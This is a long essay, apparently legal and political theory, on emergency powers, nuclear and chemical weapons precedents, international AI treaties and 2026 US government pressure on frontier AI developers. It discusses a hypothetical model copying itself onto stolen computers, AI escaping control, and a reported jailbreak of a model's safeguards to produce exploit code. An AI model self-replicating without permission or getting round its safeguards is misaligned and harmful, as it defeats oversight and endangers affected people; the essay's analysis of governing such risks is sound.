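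Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule, two American law professors, drew the opposite lesson from such cases. In *Terror in the Balance* (2007) they argued that judges and legislators should defer to the executive in an emergency, because it has better information and acts faster. They expected elections and public opinion to restrain the executive. They also doubted Higgs's ratchet, since courts and legislatures have often reasserted themselves once a danger passed.

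The argument that judges should defer to the president's superior information depends on presidents declaring emergencies in good faith. When Trump declared the border-wall emergency, he said "I didn't need to do this" and added that he preferred to build faster. A judge in that case would have had no superior information to defer to. With AI, the government may lack superior information even when the president acts in good faith, because AI companies' staff usually understand their models better than any official does.

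### If a model spread on its own

A flood recedes, and a war between states usually ends with a treaty. Ackerman observed that a war on terrorism has no such ending, because nobody can prove that the last plotter has given up. The danger from AI has no natural end either, and it may grow as models improve, so an official could truthfully report every year that the emergency had worsened. But a single incident might be over before a legislature could meet.

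Suppose 100 copies of a model were running on stolen computers and their number doubled every six hours. There would be 1,600 after a day and about 400,000 after three days, if the copies could find enough suitable machines. Officials would have either contained the model or failed by the end of the week in which Ackerman lets the executive act alone, before any of the votes he proposes had taken place.

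| Answer | A model spreading on its own | A dangerous capability that many people have |
|---|---|---|
| Rossiter | Works only if everyone already knows who takes charge | The term ends but the danger does not |
| Hayek | A standing committee could meet within hours | The assembly may end the powers but does not have to |
| Ackerman | The executive acts alone throughout | A minority can end the powers after about seven months |
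| Gross | Fast, if officials will risk prosecution | The public would have to keep forgiving the same offence |
| Dyzenhaus | Courts review most decisions afterwards | Judges and legislators have time to do their work |
| Posner and Vermeule | Fast, but the executive may not understand the model | Deference never ends |
| Scarry | Strong, if the drill fits the event | Little help, because a drill prepares people for an event |

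The last answer comes from Elaine Scarry, a Harvard professor of English. In *Thinking in an Emergency* (2011) she argued that people can act quickly without giving up thought if they do the thinking beforehand and practise until they can act at once. Her examples include cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR), Switzerland's network of fallout shelters and agreements among rural Canadians to help one another. A bystander who knows CPR uses the method he learned, without stopping to debate or asking for special authority.

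A good drill can work before people know exactly what caused the emergency, though Schmitt would fairly object that they can rehearse only for what they foresee. Chest compressions keep blood moving whatever stopped the heart. Disconnecting infected machines would similarly slow a spreading model whether it had escaped by accident or a criminal had released it.

American stock exchanges already use a rule of this kind. If the S&P 500 falls 7 per cent in a day, the exchanges stop trading for 15 minutes. They stop again at 13 per cent, and at 20 per cent they close until the next day. The rule halted trading four times in March 2020, and no official had to decide whether the market was in crisis.

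An AI statute could work similarly: "When a judge certifies that a model is copying itself to computers without their owners' permission, every operator of more than 1,000 AI chips must suspend the tasks listed in the Schedule for 72 hours." A judge would be on call day and night, as judges already are for urgent warrants. Operators would know their duty in advance and could practise it. The rule would name nobody and each suspension would end automatically, so it would pass nearly all the tests for a general rule even though it applied in a crisis.

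It would still have serious limits. Copies on smaller machines or in other countries would keep running. Hospitals might depend on the suspended tasks, so the Schedule would need exceptions, and a capable model might hide among the exempted tasks. The judge would also have to act on poor evidence. In his speech Sanders suggested that recent failures of banking, air travel and email might be the start of "catastrophic breakdowns" in the country's infrastructure. The administration said they were not major coordinated cyberattacks. A shutdown ordered because of those failures would probably have added to the disruption. Requiring evidence from two independent laboratories would prevent some false alarms, but it would also delay any shutdown.

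Some events will not fit the statute, and someone will have to improvise. Hayek's standing committee is the best available choice for this because it can meet quickly and does not gain the powers it grants. Its orders should lapse within days. Affected companies should be able to challenge them in court and claim compensation if they prove unjustified, as Ackerman proposes for people whom the state wrongly detains.

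### If the danger stayed

Suppose someone publishes a model that can help an amateur make a pandemic virus, and a million people download it. Officials can search some homes, but they cannot recall every copy. The useful measures, such as screening DNA orders and stockpiling vaccines, would take years and have no obvious end. An emergency declaration might start them sooner, but it would then last as long as the copies existed, which could be forever.

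Ackerman's rising majorities seem badly suited to this case, since 21 senators could end the government's emergency powers while the danger was at its worst. He designed them for attacks that frighten people without threatening the state's existence, and he admitted that no legal structure would save civil liberties if attacks became too frequent. But the legislature has another means of protection, because it can pass an ordinary statute by an ordinary majority at any time in those seven months. The rising majorities would then set a deadline for replacing directions with rules.

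A statute can make emergency powers part of ordinary law as easily as it can replace them. In November 1974, after bombs killed 21 people in Birmingham, the British Parliament took about two days to pass the Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act, which let the police hold suspects for up to a week without charge. Parliament renewed or re-enacted it for 26 years. It then put many of the same powers into the Terrorism Act 2000, which has no expiry date.

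A simple safeguard would be to make every emergency order expire on a fixed date, even if no replacement is ready, and to allow a new declaration only after a new event. Officials could not renew an emergency by reporting that last year's danger remained or had slowly grown. They would have to persuade the legislature to write a rule. If it refused, the country would be less protected than its officials thought safe, and they could not lawfully close the gap by giving orders.

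## War, rivalry and the nuclear precedent

Legislators will find it hardest to let an emergency order lapse when they believe a foreign rival would gain. Oakeshott thought war had done more than any criticism of nomocracy to turn states into enterprises. According to Law & Liberty, he ended his London lectures by calling a state at war "a paradigm case of telocracy". If he was right, even a well-drafted rule-based regime for AI could fail because governments are racing one another.

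### How war turns a state into an enterprise

Even a government that upheld only general rules would have to look after its citizens' interests in dealings with other states. It could not decide which alliance to join or how many ships to build by applying a general rule, so foreign policy always involves choosing ends and giving orders. This work occupies a few ministries in peacetime but spreads to the rest of the government when an enemy threatens to destroy the state. Oakeshott thought that a legal doctrine invented to cover such emergencies was only "another way of saying that necessity knows no law".

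*Civil Association and International Society* (Orsi, 2014) collects what Oakeshott wrote about war in his books and private notebooks. He believed that states once fought to settle disputes within a system they all accepted, but that after 1918 they fought to remake the world. A war with that aim has no obvious stopping point, unlike a war over a province, which ends when one side holds it. He also blamed colonies, which European governments ran as businesses even when they respected the law at home.

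Oakeshott dismissed Kant's hope that a Europe of republics would be at peace. He argued that a constitution settles who governs but not what the government is for, so a democracy can become an enterprise as easily as a monarchy can.

### Whether the danger or the rivalry does the work

War combines great danger with intense rivalry, so we cannot tell from war alone which of them changes the state. Two peacetime cases come closer to separating their effects. In 1987 governments agreed in Montreal to cut production of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. The danger was global, but no country could get ahead of another by destroying more ozone. The treaty set limits that followed a published schedule, and manufacturers chose their own substitutes.

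Landing on the Moon protected nobody, but after the Soviet Union put the first satellite and the first man into orbit, President Kennedy made it a goal and set a deadline. By 1966 NASA was spending more than 4 per cent of the federal budget.

The Moon programme suggests that rivalry can create a national enterprise without any danger, and the response to ozone-destroying chemicals suggests that governments can sometimes meet a danger with rules when there is little rivalry. Both cases are weak evidence, since substitutes for the chemicals were fairly cheap and the Moon programme used people's taxes but conscripted nobody. Nuclear energy is a better guide to AI because it involved both danger and rivalry, and the United States governed it in two very different ways within eight years.

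### The Atomic Energy Acts

In December 1945, four months after Hiroshima, Senator Brien McMahon introduced the bill that became the Atomic Energy Act. The bill gave the state ownership of fissionable material, the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction. But according to Wikipedia's *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, it also had a section on "Dissemination of Information", which called for officials to release nuclear knowledge "with the utmost liberality". In February 1946 newspapers reported that a Soviet spy ring in Canada had sought atomic secrets. By the time President Truman signed the Act on 1 August, Congress had replaced that section with one on "Control of Information".

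The physics was the same in August as in December, so the secrecy probably owed more to the rivalry with the Soviet Union than to the bomb's power. State ownership is harder to attribute to either cause, because McMahon had proposed it from the start.

The final text, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* (1946), provided for government control of "the production, ownership, and use of fissionable material". A new Atomic Energy Commission owned the material and the plants that made it, and companies such as General Electric ran plants as its contractors. The Act also created a category of "restricted data" covering all data on making or using atomic weapons, whoever had discovered them. Lawyers later called such information "born secret", because a physicist's idea about bombs became an official secret as soon as the physicist had it.

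The secrecy rule was closer in form to a general rule than state ownership was, since it singled nobody out and anyone could obey it by keeping quiet. But the Commission alone decided what to release, and citizens could hardly judge the policy without access to the facts. The rule also cut allies off from American research. Britain, which had helped build the wartime bomb, therefore developed its own and tested it in 1952.

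In 1954 Congress let private companies own reactors and use nuclear fuel under licence, gave them access to technical information and relaxed the limits on patents. The encyclopedia entry *Atomic Energy Act 68 Stat 919 (1954)* notes that courts could review the Atomic Energy Commission's licensing. The Commission still owned the fuel. In 1964 Congress dropped its finding that national security required this ownership, but the notes to the statute on CustomsMobile show that Congress left the Commission's powers of control intact.

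The danger and the rivalry both persisted in 1954. That March the government tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, on Bikini Atoll. Nielsen recounts that its designers expected 6 megatons and got 15, because they had misjudged how one form of lithium would behave. State ownership had not prevented this mistake, and more than a thousand people were seriously exposed to radiation.

Secrecy had become harder to justify. The Soviet Union had tested its own bomb in 1949, so there was less to hide, and both it and Britain were building power reactors. Rivalry, which had helped to close the field in 1946, was now a reason to open part of it. This qualifies Oakeshott's claim, because a government that wants to win may decide that private firms will help it win faster.

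The 1954 Act still fell well short of government by general rules. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's page *Governing Legislation* quotes the Act's policy that the development of atomic energy "shall be directed so as to promote world peace", along with general welfare and free competition. In 1968 a federal appeals court called the Act "virtually unique" in how much it left to the Atomic Energy Commission. Until 1974 that agency both promoted the industry and licensed it, and in 1957 Congress capped operators' liability to attract them to the industry.

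The government kept control of nuclear weapons and the secrets of how they work. In 1979 it obtained an injunction to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an article on how the hydrogen bomb works. The writer, Howard Morland, had pieced it together largely from public sources. The government dropped the case after others published similar material.

Congress could separate civil power from weapons partly because the two differ physically. Most power reactors use uranium enriched to 3 to 5 per cent, while weapons designers generally want about 90 per cent. The separation has never been complete. India made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use, and since 2003 a power station in Tennessee has also made tritium for American warheads.

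AI has no equivalent of the uranium enrichment level. Nielsen argues that any deep enough understanding of nature serves both good and bad ends. Even with nuclear technology, governments separated civilian from military materials better than they separated the knowledge. The same AI model can find a flaw in a hospital's software for the hospital to repair or for a criminal to exploit. A government that wanted to own the military part of AI and license the rest would struggle to tell them apart.

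### Scarry's monarchy

In *Thermonuclear Monarchy* (2014), Elaine Scarry argues that nuclear weapons have damaged American government more than any statute on fissile material could repair. She says the Constitution put two checks on war. Congress has to declare it, and many citizens have to agree to fight it, since soldiers can refuse or desert. A nuclear arsenal lets one person kill millions without the consent of either. In her view, having such weapons therefore changes the form of government even if nobody fires them.

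Congress last declared war in 1942. In 1974 President Nixon told visiting congressmen that he could pick up a telephone and 25 minutes later 70 million people would be dead. According to *The President and the Bomb*, people often cite the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 as the only statutory basis for the president's authority to launch nuclear weapons, but the Act contains nothing about using them.

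Defenders of the present system reply that a missile from Russia would arrive in about half an hour, too soon for any legislature to debate a response. The framers of the Constitution changed Congress's power from "make war" to "declare war" partly so that the president could repel sudden attacks. Congress also votes money for the arsenal every year and could forbid a president to strike first, as some members have proposed since 2016. President Truman sent an army to Korea in 1950 without a declaration of war, so Congress was already losing its check on wars fought with conventional weapons.

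The need to respond quickly explains why one person may need the power to answer a nuclear attack, but not why one person should be free to order a first strike, which a president could plan for weeks. A statute could separate the two decisions. Nuclear weapons made it easy to remove the decision to start a war from legal control, but politicians chose to leave it outside the law.

Scarry's point about soldiers applies to AI more directly than her point about Congress does. If AI systems could do the work of an army or a police force, a ruler would no longer need thousands of people to obey an order. A law requiring an officer to approve each use of force would help, but a ruler could replace one reluctant officer much more easily than a reluctant army.

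### The Chemical Weapons Convention

Governments dealt with poison gas in a more rule-like way. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997 and has 193 member states, each state promises "never under any circumstances" to develop, make, hold or use chemical weapons. The promise holds even if an enemy uses gas first. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 had banned only use, and many states had reserved the right to retaliate.

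Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry or medicine, and its type and amount suit that purpose. This rule, which lawyers call the general purpose criterion, covers even poisons invented after the treaty was written. To make the rule enforceable, the Convention also lists particular chemicals in three schedules. A factory that handles more than a set quantity of a listed chemical must declare it, and inspectors from an international organisation in The Hague make routine visits to check the declarations. The inspectors have no say in what the company sells or studies. The Convention also assigned states with stockpiles a task that would end, which was to destroy them. The United States finished destroying the last declared stockpile in July 2023.

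The Chemical Weapons Convention has not stopped every attack. Syria joined in 2013 and used the nerve agent sarin in 2017. Members may demand an inspection of any suspicious site at short notice, but none has ever done so. The Convention's broad definition of a chemical weapon has also caused trouble. Carol Anne Bond, a Pennsylvania woman, put toxic chemicals on the door handle of her husband's lover, who suffered a burnt thumb. Federal prosecutors charged Bond under the law that implements the Convention, but the Supreme Court ruled in 2014 that Congress had not meant the law to cover such an ordinary crime. A ban on "dangerous AI" with an equally broad definition would need to be narrowed in the same way.

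Three things helped the Convention work. Inspectors could see many of the inputs, because nerve agents need particular precursors and industrial equipment. Gas drifts, and it had little military value against troops with masks. States with modern armies shared an interest in denying a cheap weapon to everyone else, and chemical companies preferred inspections to losing their export markets.

A general prohibition can fail when the inputs to a weapon are hard to see. The treaty banning biological weapons, which took effect in 1975, has a similar general prohibition but no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then employed tens of thousands of people on a secret biological weapons programme.

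| | Can outsiders see the inputs? | Is military value low? | Do states share an interest in a ban? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Mostly | No | In stopping newcomers |
| Chemical weapons | Partly | Yes, against a modern army | Yes |
| Biological weapons | Hardly | Probably | Yes, though one signatory cheated on a huge scale |
| Frontier AI in general | Yes, while training needs many chips | No | No |
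| AI that nobody can control | The same | Yes, for everyone | Yes, if they agree on what it is |

Frontier AI as a whole resembles nuclear weapons in its military value, and its great commercial value makes it even harder to restrict. But AI that escapes everyone's control would be useless as a weapon because it would not obey the state that built it, so a ban on such AI alone would resemble the ban on poison gas. Even this narrower ban would be difficult because each government may think its own engineers can keep control, and a powerful model is very valuable until it escapes.

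### Winning as a national purpose

In July 2025 the White House published its AI Action Plan under the title *Winning the Race*. Its first sentence describes the United States as "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI, which the plan then compares to the space race. In November 2025 President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a programme to use AI in science, with an order comparing it to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb. This language fits an observation in Law & Liberty's *Michael Oakeshott's Liberalism and its Rule of Law* that people who want a state with a purpose tend to talk of emergency, war and necessity.

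China has stated its purpose at least as openly. In a 2017 plan it set the goal of becoming the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. In April 2025 President Xi Jinping told the Communist Party's Politburo to use the "new whole-nation system", under which the state concentrates money and talent on chosen technologies. That August the government set a target of more than 70 per cent adoption of AI devices and agents by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. In its proposals for the five-year plan that began in 2026, the party called for "extraordinary measures" on computer chips and other key technologies.

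Both countries also make rules. Since September 2025 China has required online services, whoever provides them, to label AI-generated content, and the American plan recommends that institutions with federal research funding buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their customers. But a government that has set out to win will judge a safety rule partly by whether it slows the country down, so it can treat every rule as provisional even if it sincerely wants safe models.

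A defender of the American plan could answer that the government is only looking after its citizens' interests abroad, which Oakeshott allowed. The plan also works mostly by removing regulations and speeding up building permits, so companies can legally ignore the race. This is a fair defence of much of the plan. But "dominance" is an objective that is never finally achieved, because a lead can always be longer, whereas a country can reach the point of having enough AI to deter an attack. The plan also recommends that the Defense Department arrange priority access to companies' computing power in a national emergency. The companies would agree to this rather than have their computing power requisitioned, but the agreement would still prepare them for a part in the state's project.

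A race between two states also makes each one's purpose depend on the other's. Neither legislature can end the race alone, and each can cite the other's plan as proof that stopping would be reckless. Domestic law cannot solve this problem, however well it meets the tests for a general rule.

### Rules between states

The political theorist Terry Nardin extended Oakeshott's distinction to relations between states in *Law, Morality, and the Relations of States* (1983). In a purposive association, states cooperate toward a result they all want, as members of a military alliance do. In a practical association, they share only rules of conduct, such as respect for one another's borders and diplomats, and pursue different and often conflicting ends. Even enemies can belong to a practical association, which makes the idea relevant to the United States and China.

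Nardin thought that practical association came first logically. States can make a treaty for a common goal only if they already accept that treaties bind, and no treaty can create that rule. Christian Reus-Smit, another theorist of international relations, objected that every historical society of states began with a shared identity and beliefs. Orsi replies that such shared values can be limits on how states behave rather than goals to achieve.

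Oakeshott doubted that states could form a civil association, because no world legislature exists to make or repeal their laws. Nardin (2000), in *International pluralism and the rule of law*, is less strict. He describes international law as a mixture of noninstrumental rules and instruments for achieving particular goals, and he sees no injustice in using it for a substantive purpose as long as states follow the basic rules. Those rules forbid a state to coerce others for its own ends but allow it to use force, within limits, against a state that breaks them.

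A treaty on dangerous AI could be of the practical kind if it forbade every state the same acts and left each to enforce the ban in its own way. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement was not a treaty, but it shows the form, because both governments can fully comply without helping each other. A treaty whose governing body revised the limits every year to keep the world's total risk as low as possible would be purposive. Oakeshott noticed a similar change in ideas of world peace between the League of Nations and the United Nations, and called the result "world management".

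Equal duties are the hardest part of governing by general rules. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 allows nuclear weapons only to states that had exploded a device before 1 January 1967. It names no country, but it has the same fault as Germany's cattle tariff, because no newcomer can qualify. An AI treaty that let the United States and China keep their most powerful models and forbade anyone else to build them would share that fault, though it might be easier to negotiate than one with equal duties.

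### The proposals

The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that expects superintelligence to cause human extinction unless governments stop it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and supervise those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Owners would have to move any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips to a monitored site. If each chip performed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 16 of them would need about five years to reach 10²⁴, so people with unmonitored machines could not easily break the ban.

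These limits take the form of a general rule, though a severe one that would have outlawed DeepSeek's V3, a 2024 model. The draft moves closer to management when it restricts research that could make AI more capable or help people evade inspection. Officials would have to decide which research to restrict and keep adding to the list, much as the Atomic Energy Commission decided what physicists could publish. MIRI defends this by arguing that a limit on computing power will fail if researchers keep finding ways to need less of it. That is probably true, so a strict compute treaty tends to lead to control of research.

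The Global Call for AI Red Lines, which more than 200 prominent people signed in September 2025, is much looser. It asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things AI must never do, and its suggestions included controlling nuclear weapons and copying itself without permission. China's July 2025 proposal for a World AI Cooperation Organisation is more about sharing the technology and coordinating development.

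In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang suggested managing without a treaty. They predicted that states would sabotage any rival that tried to gain sole control of superintelligence, and that the threat of sabotage would deter such attempts.

| Proposal | What holds states back | Rules or purpose |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft agreement | Compute limits, monitored chips and research controls | Rules, with management of research |
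| Global Call for AI Red Lines | Prohibitions that governments have to define | Rules, if the definitions are clear |
| World AI Cooperation Organisation | Very little | A common purpose |
| *Superintelligence Strategy* | Fear of sabotage | Neither, since the relationship rests on force |

A government that joins a treaty for a common purpose loses less than a citizen whose state adopts such a purpose, because most treaties let their members withdraw. But members may also try to enforce a treaty against states that never joined. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, wrote in 2023 that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. Nardin's rules might allow this as defence against a grave and imminent danger, but not as punishment for breaking a treaty that the target never signed. A prohibition can come to bind outsiders by custom, as the bans on piracy and the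 slave trade did. A new AI treaty would have no such custom behind it, so its members would have to show that the particular data centre was dangerous enough to justify an act of war.

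## Judging a real case: United States control of frontier models in 2026

In 2026 the United States government gained considerable control over frontier AI without a treaty, a declared AI emergency or a new statute. It used a procurement label, an executive order, a letter to one company and, reportedly, a private request to two. Each can be judged by the six questions that separate a general rule from a managerial direction. Four matter most here: whether officials published the duty beforehand, whether it applied to anyone who did the same thing, whether a company could fully meet it, and whether a court could decide if the company had met it.

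### The Pentagon and its supplier

The first dispute began over a contract. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use its model Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The Defense Department refused any restrictions and designated the company a "supply-chain risk", a label meant for suppliers that might expose the military to sabotage or spying. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) dates the designation to February, and Fortune (2026) to March, after contract talks failed.

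A government has to choose its own suppliers, and an army that won't buy a model with conditions attached is only running its own organisation. The designation went further by declaring Anthropic a danger. It also named only that company, and the surest way for Anthropic to get it removed was to give up the conditions it had asked for.

Courts reviewed the designation, with conflicting results. In August a federal court in California found it was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

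Both rulings can be correct because they concern different laws, but a supplier could hardly tell from them whether it may safely refuse the Pentagon's terms. The appeals court's reasoning also applies to more companies than the designation did. Any developer that hosts and updates its own models can influence them, so a general rule based on that risk would have covered Anthropic's competitors too.

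### Executive Order 14409

The White House planned to sign an order on frontier models in May. The draft allowed 90 days for a voluntary review. According to *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026), the White House invited the heads of the main AI companies to a ceremony, then called it off about three hours beforehand, when some were already on their way. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, had phoned the president that morning, reportedly to pass on fears that the review would turn into licensing.

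President Trump signed a version with a shorter review on 2 June. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), as published in the Federal Register, lets a developer ask the government whether a new model counts as a "covered frontier model". If it does, the developer may give officials access for up to 30 days and help them choose "trusted partners" who will receive the model early. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects military networks, decides which models are covered, using a classified benchmark of their hacking ability.

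The order states that it does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", so formally it imposes no duty on developers. It mostly instructs government departments, and Hayek thought every government needed rules of that kind.

Two details make it less mild. The 30 days come before the developer releases the model to the trusted partners, not to the public, and the order does not limit how long the partners may have the model to themselves. The disclaimer covers only the section of the order that creates the review, so officials could still restrict a model under some other law, and they did so ten days later.

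### Nineteen days without Fable

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of its newest model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of organisations that use it to find and repair software flaws. On 12 June the company received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the Secretary of Commerce. According to *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by News Times, Anthropic had to obtain "an individually-validated license" before sending either model abroad or giving any "foreign person" access to it. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and set no end date for the requirement.

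Journalists called this both an export control and a ban on foreign users. Legally, it was a requirement to obtain an export licence. It worked as a ban on foreign users because American regulations treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's own country. The requirement therefore covered even Anthropic's foreign employees. The company could not immediately and reliably check its users' nationality, so the requirement led to a shutdown for everyone.

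Lutnick relied on two provisions. A section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. A regulation lets the Commerce Department tell a company privately that it needs a licence for an item that might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries.

Lawyers doubted that either reached this far. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the department had issued three opinions since 2009 treating remote use of software as not an export. A bill to give the department power over remote access was still before Congress, which suggests that the bill's sponsors thought the department lacked that power. The regulation concerns countries such as China and Russia, but the letter applied equally to a Canadian. The government could reply that a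 foreign laboratory can copy much of a model's ability by asking it an enormous number of questions and training on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing, because the same regulations do not treat giving a foreigner a finished program as a deemed export, even though an engineer could work out its source code with enough work.

Lutnick gave no reason for the restriction. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Amazon researchers had found a way round Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code that exploited a flaw. Anthropic reports that every other model it tested, including much weaker ones, could write the same code. Anthropic is not a neutral source, but Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, added little when he testified to a House committee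 in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he said the government had relied on its own evaluation of the risk, and that other departments had not reviewed the decision because the law did not require them to.

Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House had already asked for the missing information in a letter of 18 June (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked whether the department had judged every developer's models by the same standard, and what criteria it would use to lift the restriction. If the department had no answer to the first question, the duty was not general, and without an answer to the second, Anthropic could not know how to comply.

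The restriction ended in stages. On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos to a list of organisations. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that there were more than 100 of them. He withdrew the whole requirement on 30 June, after 18 days, and users regained access the next day. A software company with staff in Canada had sued on 23 June, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* records that the company dropped the case once access returned. No judge therefore ruled on whether the letter was lawful. American courts can sometimes decide a dispute that has already ended if it is likely to recur, but the plaintiff has to keep paying for the lawsuit.

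Anthropic made concessions as well. It trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time but interrupts harmless programming work more often. It promised the government earlier access to new models, staff to work beside official testers, teams for "shared government priorities" and "a significant compute allocation" for government testing and research. No general rule could demand computing power for government research, but Anthropic promised it on the day the government lifted its restriction. Anthropic describes some of the package as continuing nearly two years of cooperation, and outsiders cannot tell how much of it officials asked for. But Lutnick had cited such a commitment when he eased the controls. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* quotes him as writing that Anthropic would "work with the US government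 on protocols and standards and releases".

No one has reported that OpenAI received such a letter. But on 26 June, at the government's request, it released its new model, GPT-5.6, to a short list of partners first.

### A voluntary review on unpublished terms

The executive order gave officials until 1 August to settle how the voluntary review would work. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they finished on time, but that the White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would use it. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) listed which models it covered as one of the questions outsiders could not answer. Later news coverage does not report its publication.

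Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that large developers have read the framework, while officials largely left developers of open-source models out of the preview. A new company may therefore have to design a model without knowing whether officials will want to examine it, while its largest competitors know. A coalition of groups from left and right has asked the White House to publish the framework.

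Congress has not replaced the arrangement. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a discussion draft of a Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which would require transparency and security testing, and an earlier bill that would require some models to be tested before release. De Mooy's *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI Framework* (2026) describes a proposed AI Incident Reporting Act, which would require the Commerce Department to tell congressional leaders about serious incidents. After the November elections, WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) predicted closer congressional oversight and advised companies to think carefully before making voluntary commitments.

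### The request to stop research

Secrecy was easier to justify in December. On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the government first, and they did not name the algorithms or disclose their methods. The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and to limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. In their joint statement, the companies did not announce a pause, but they described tighter access to the findings.

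The NSA has not published this request, and the public does not know what would end a pause. The agency had responded to the danger publicly on 2 December, when it urged all of the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to newer encryption standards.

The request could also have been written as a rule. A statute might provide: "Anyone who finds a practical way to break a widely used encryption standard must tell the agency within a day and may not publish the method for 180 days." This would bind both a lone mathematician and a large company, and the ban on publication would expire, unlike the secrecy that Congress imposed on nuclear research in 1946. Courts might still strike it down as a restraint on speech. But it would restrict publication without stopping research, which would continue elsewhere even if two companies paused. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser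 argued in December that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories.

| Action | Published beforehand? | Covers anyone who does the same? | Can a company fully meet it? | Can a court decide? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supply-chain designation | The laws were, but not the particular objection | No, it names one company | Only by satisfying the department | Yes, and two courts disagreed |
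| Review under the executive order | The order is, but not the benchmark or the framework | In form, though the NSA's director decides which models count | Yes, since it may decline, if declining is safe | Hardly, because the order creates no enforceable rights |
| Letter on Fable and Mythos | No | No, it named one company's two models | Yes, by withdrawing them, but nobody published the terms for a licence | Yes, but the case ended first |
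| Cryptography request | No | No, it went to two companies | Unknown | Probably not, without an order to challenge |

The answers to the remaining two questions, on assigning tasks and binding officials, do not improve the result. The cryptography request went furthest towards assigning tasks, because it concerned who should do which research. None of the four actions did much to bind officials.

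### Whether pressure gives more control than a statute

Critics of this record argue that an administration opposed to regulation has ended up with more power over AI companies than most regulators have. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House committee that heard Kessler, complained that private letters to single companies were replacing transparent rules. Kessler himself linked companies' voluntary cooperation to his agency's power to restrict their models. When asked what would happen if the next laboratory did not come forward, he replied that companies now know his agency has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

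Such a threat can work even if officials seldom carry it out. Suppose delaying a model for two weeks would cost a company $200 million, and a shutdown like Anthropic's would cost it $5 billion in lost sales and investment. The company should accept the delay if it thinks refusing would raise the chance of a shutdown by more than 4 percentage points. Bove notes that Anthropic had particular reason to avoid a second shutdown because it was preparing to sell shares to the public.

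A statute would restrict officials in ways that this threat does not. It would set a maximum penalty and list the grounds for refusing a model, and a company could ask a court whether officials had kept to them. A company that agrees to a request usually has no order to challenge.

American courts have sometimes found coercion in arrangements that officials called voluntary. In the 1950s a Rhode Island commission sent book distributors lists of titles it considered unsuitable for the young, and police officers visited to ask what the distributors had done about them. The state argued that the commission only gave advice. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963) the Supreme Court held that the practice was censorship, because people do not lightly disregard officials' thinly veiled threats. That ruling protects speech, though, and courts have yet to settle how far releasing an AI model counts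 as speech. The case also reached the courts only because publishers were willing to sue.

The charge is only partly right. Bove cites a Politico report that officials asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable voluntarily and that the company resisted, so pressure alone failed on that occasion. Anthropic also refused the Pentagon's terms and won one of its two cases. A company worth nearly a trillion dollars can resist such pressure, but a start-up with one product and a few months' money probably can't, and the public would be unlikely to hear that it had given way.

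### The government's best defence

Officials have good reason to keep a benchmark of hacking ability secret. Developers could train for a published test, and criminals could learn from it which weaknesses the NSA considers most useful. A fixed benchmark would also go out of date within months. Frazier and Rozenshtein cite a recent three-month period in which companies released six models, while Congress often takes years to pass a law.

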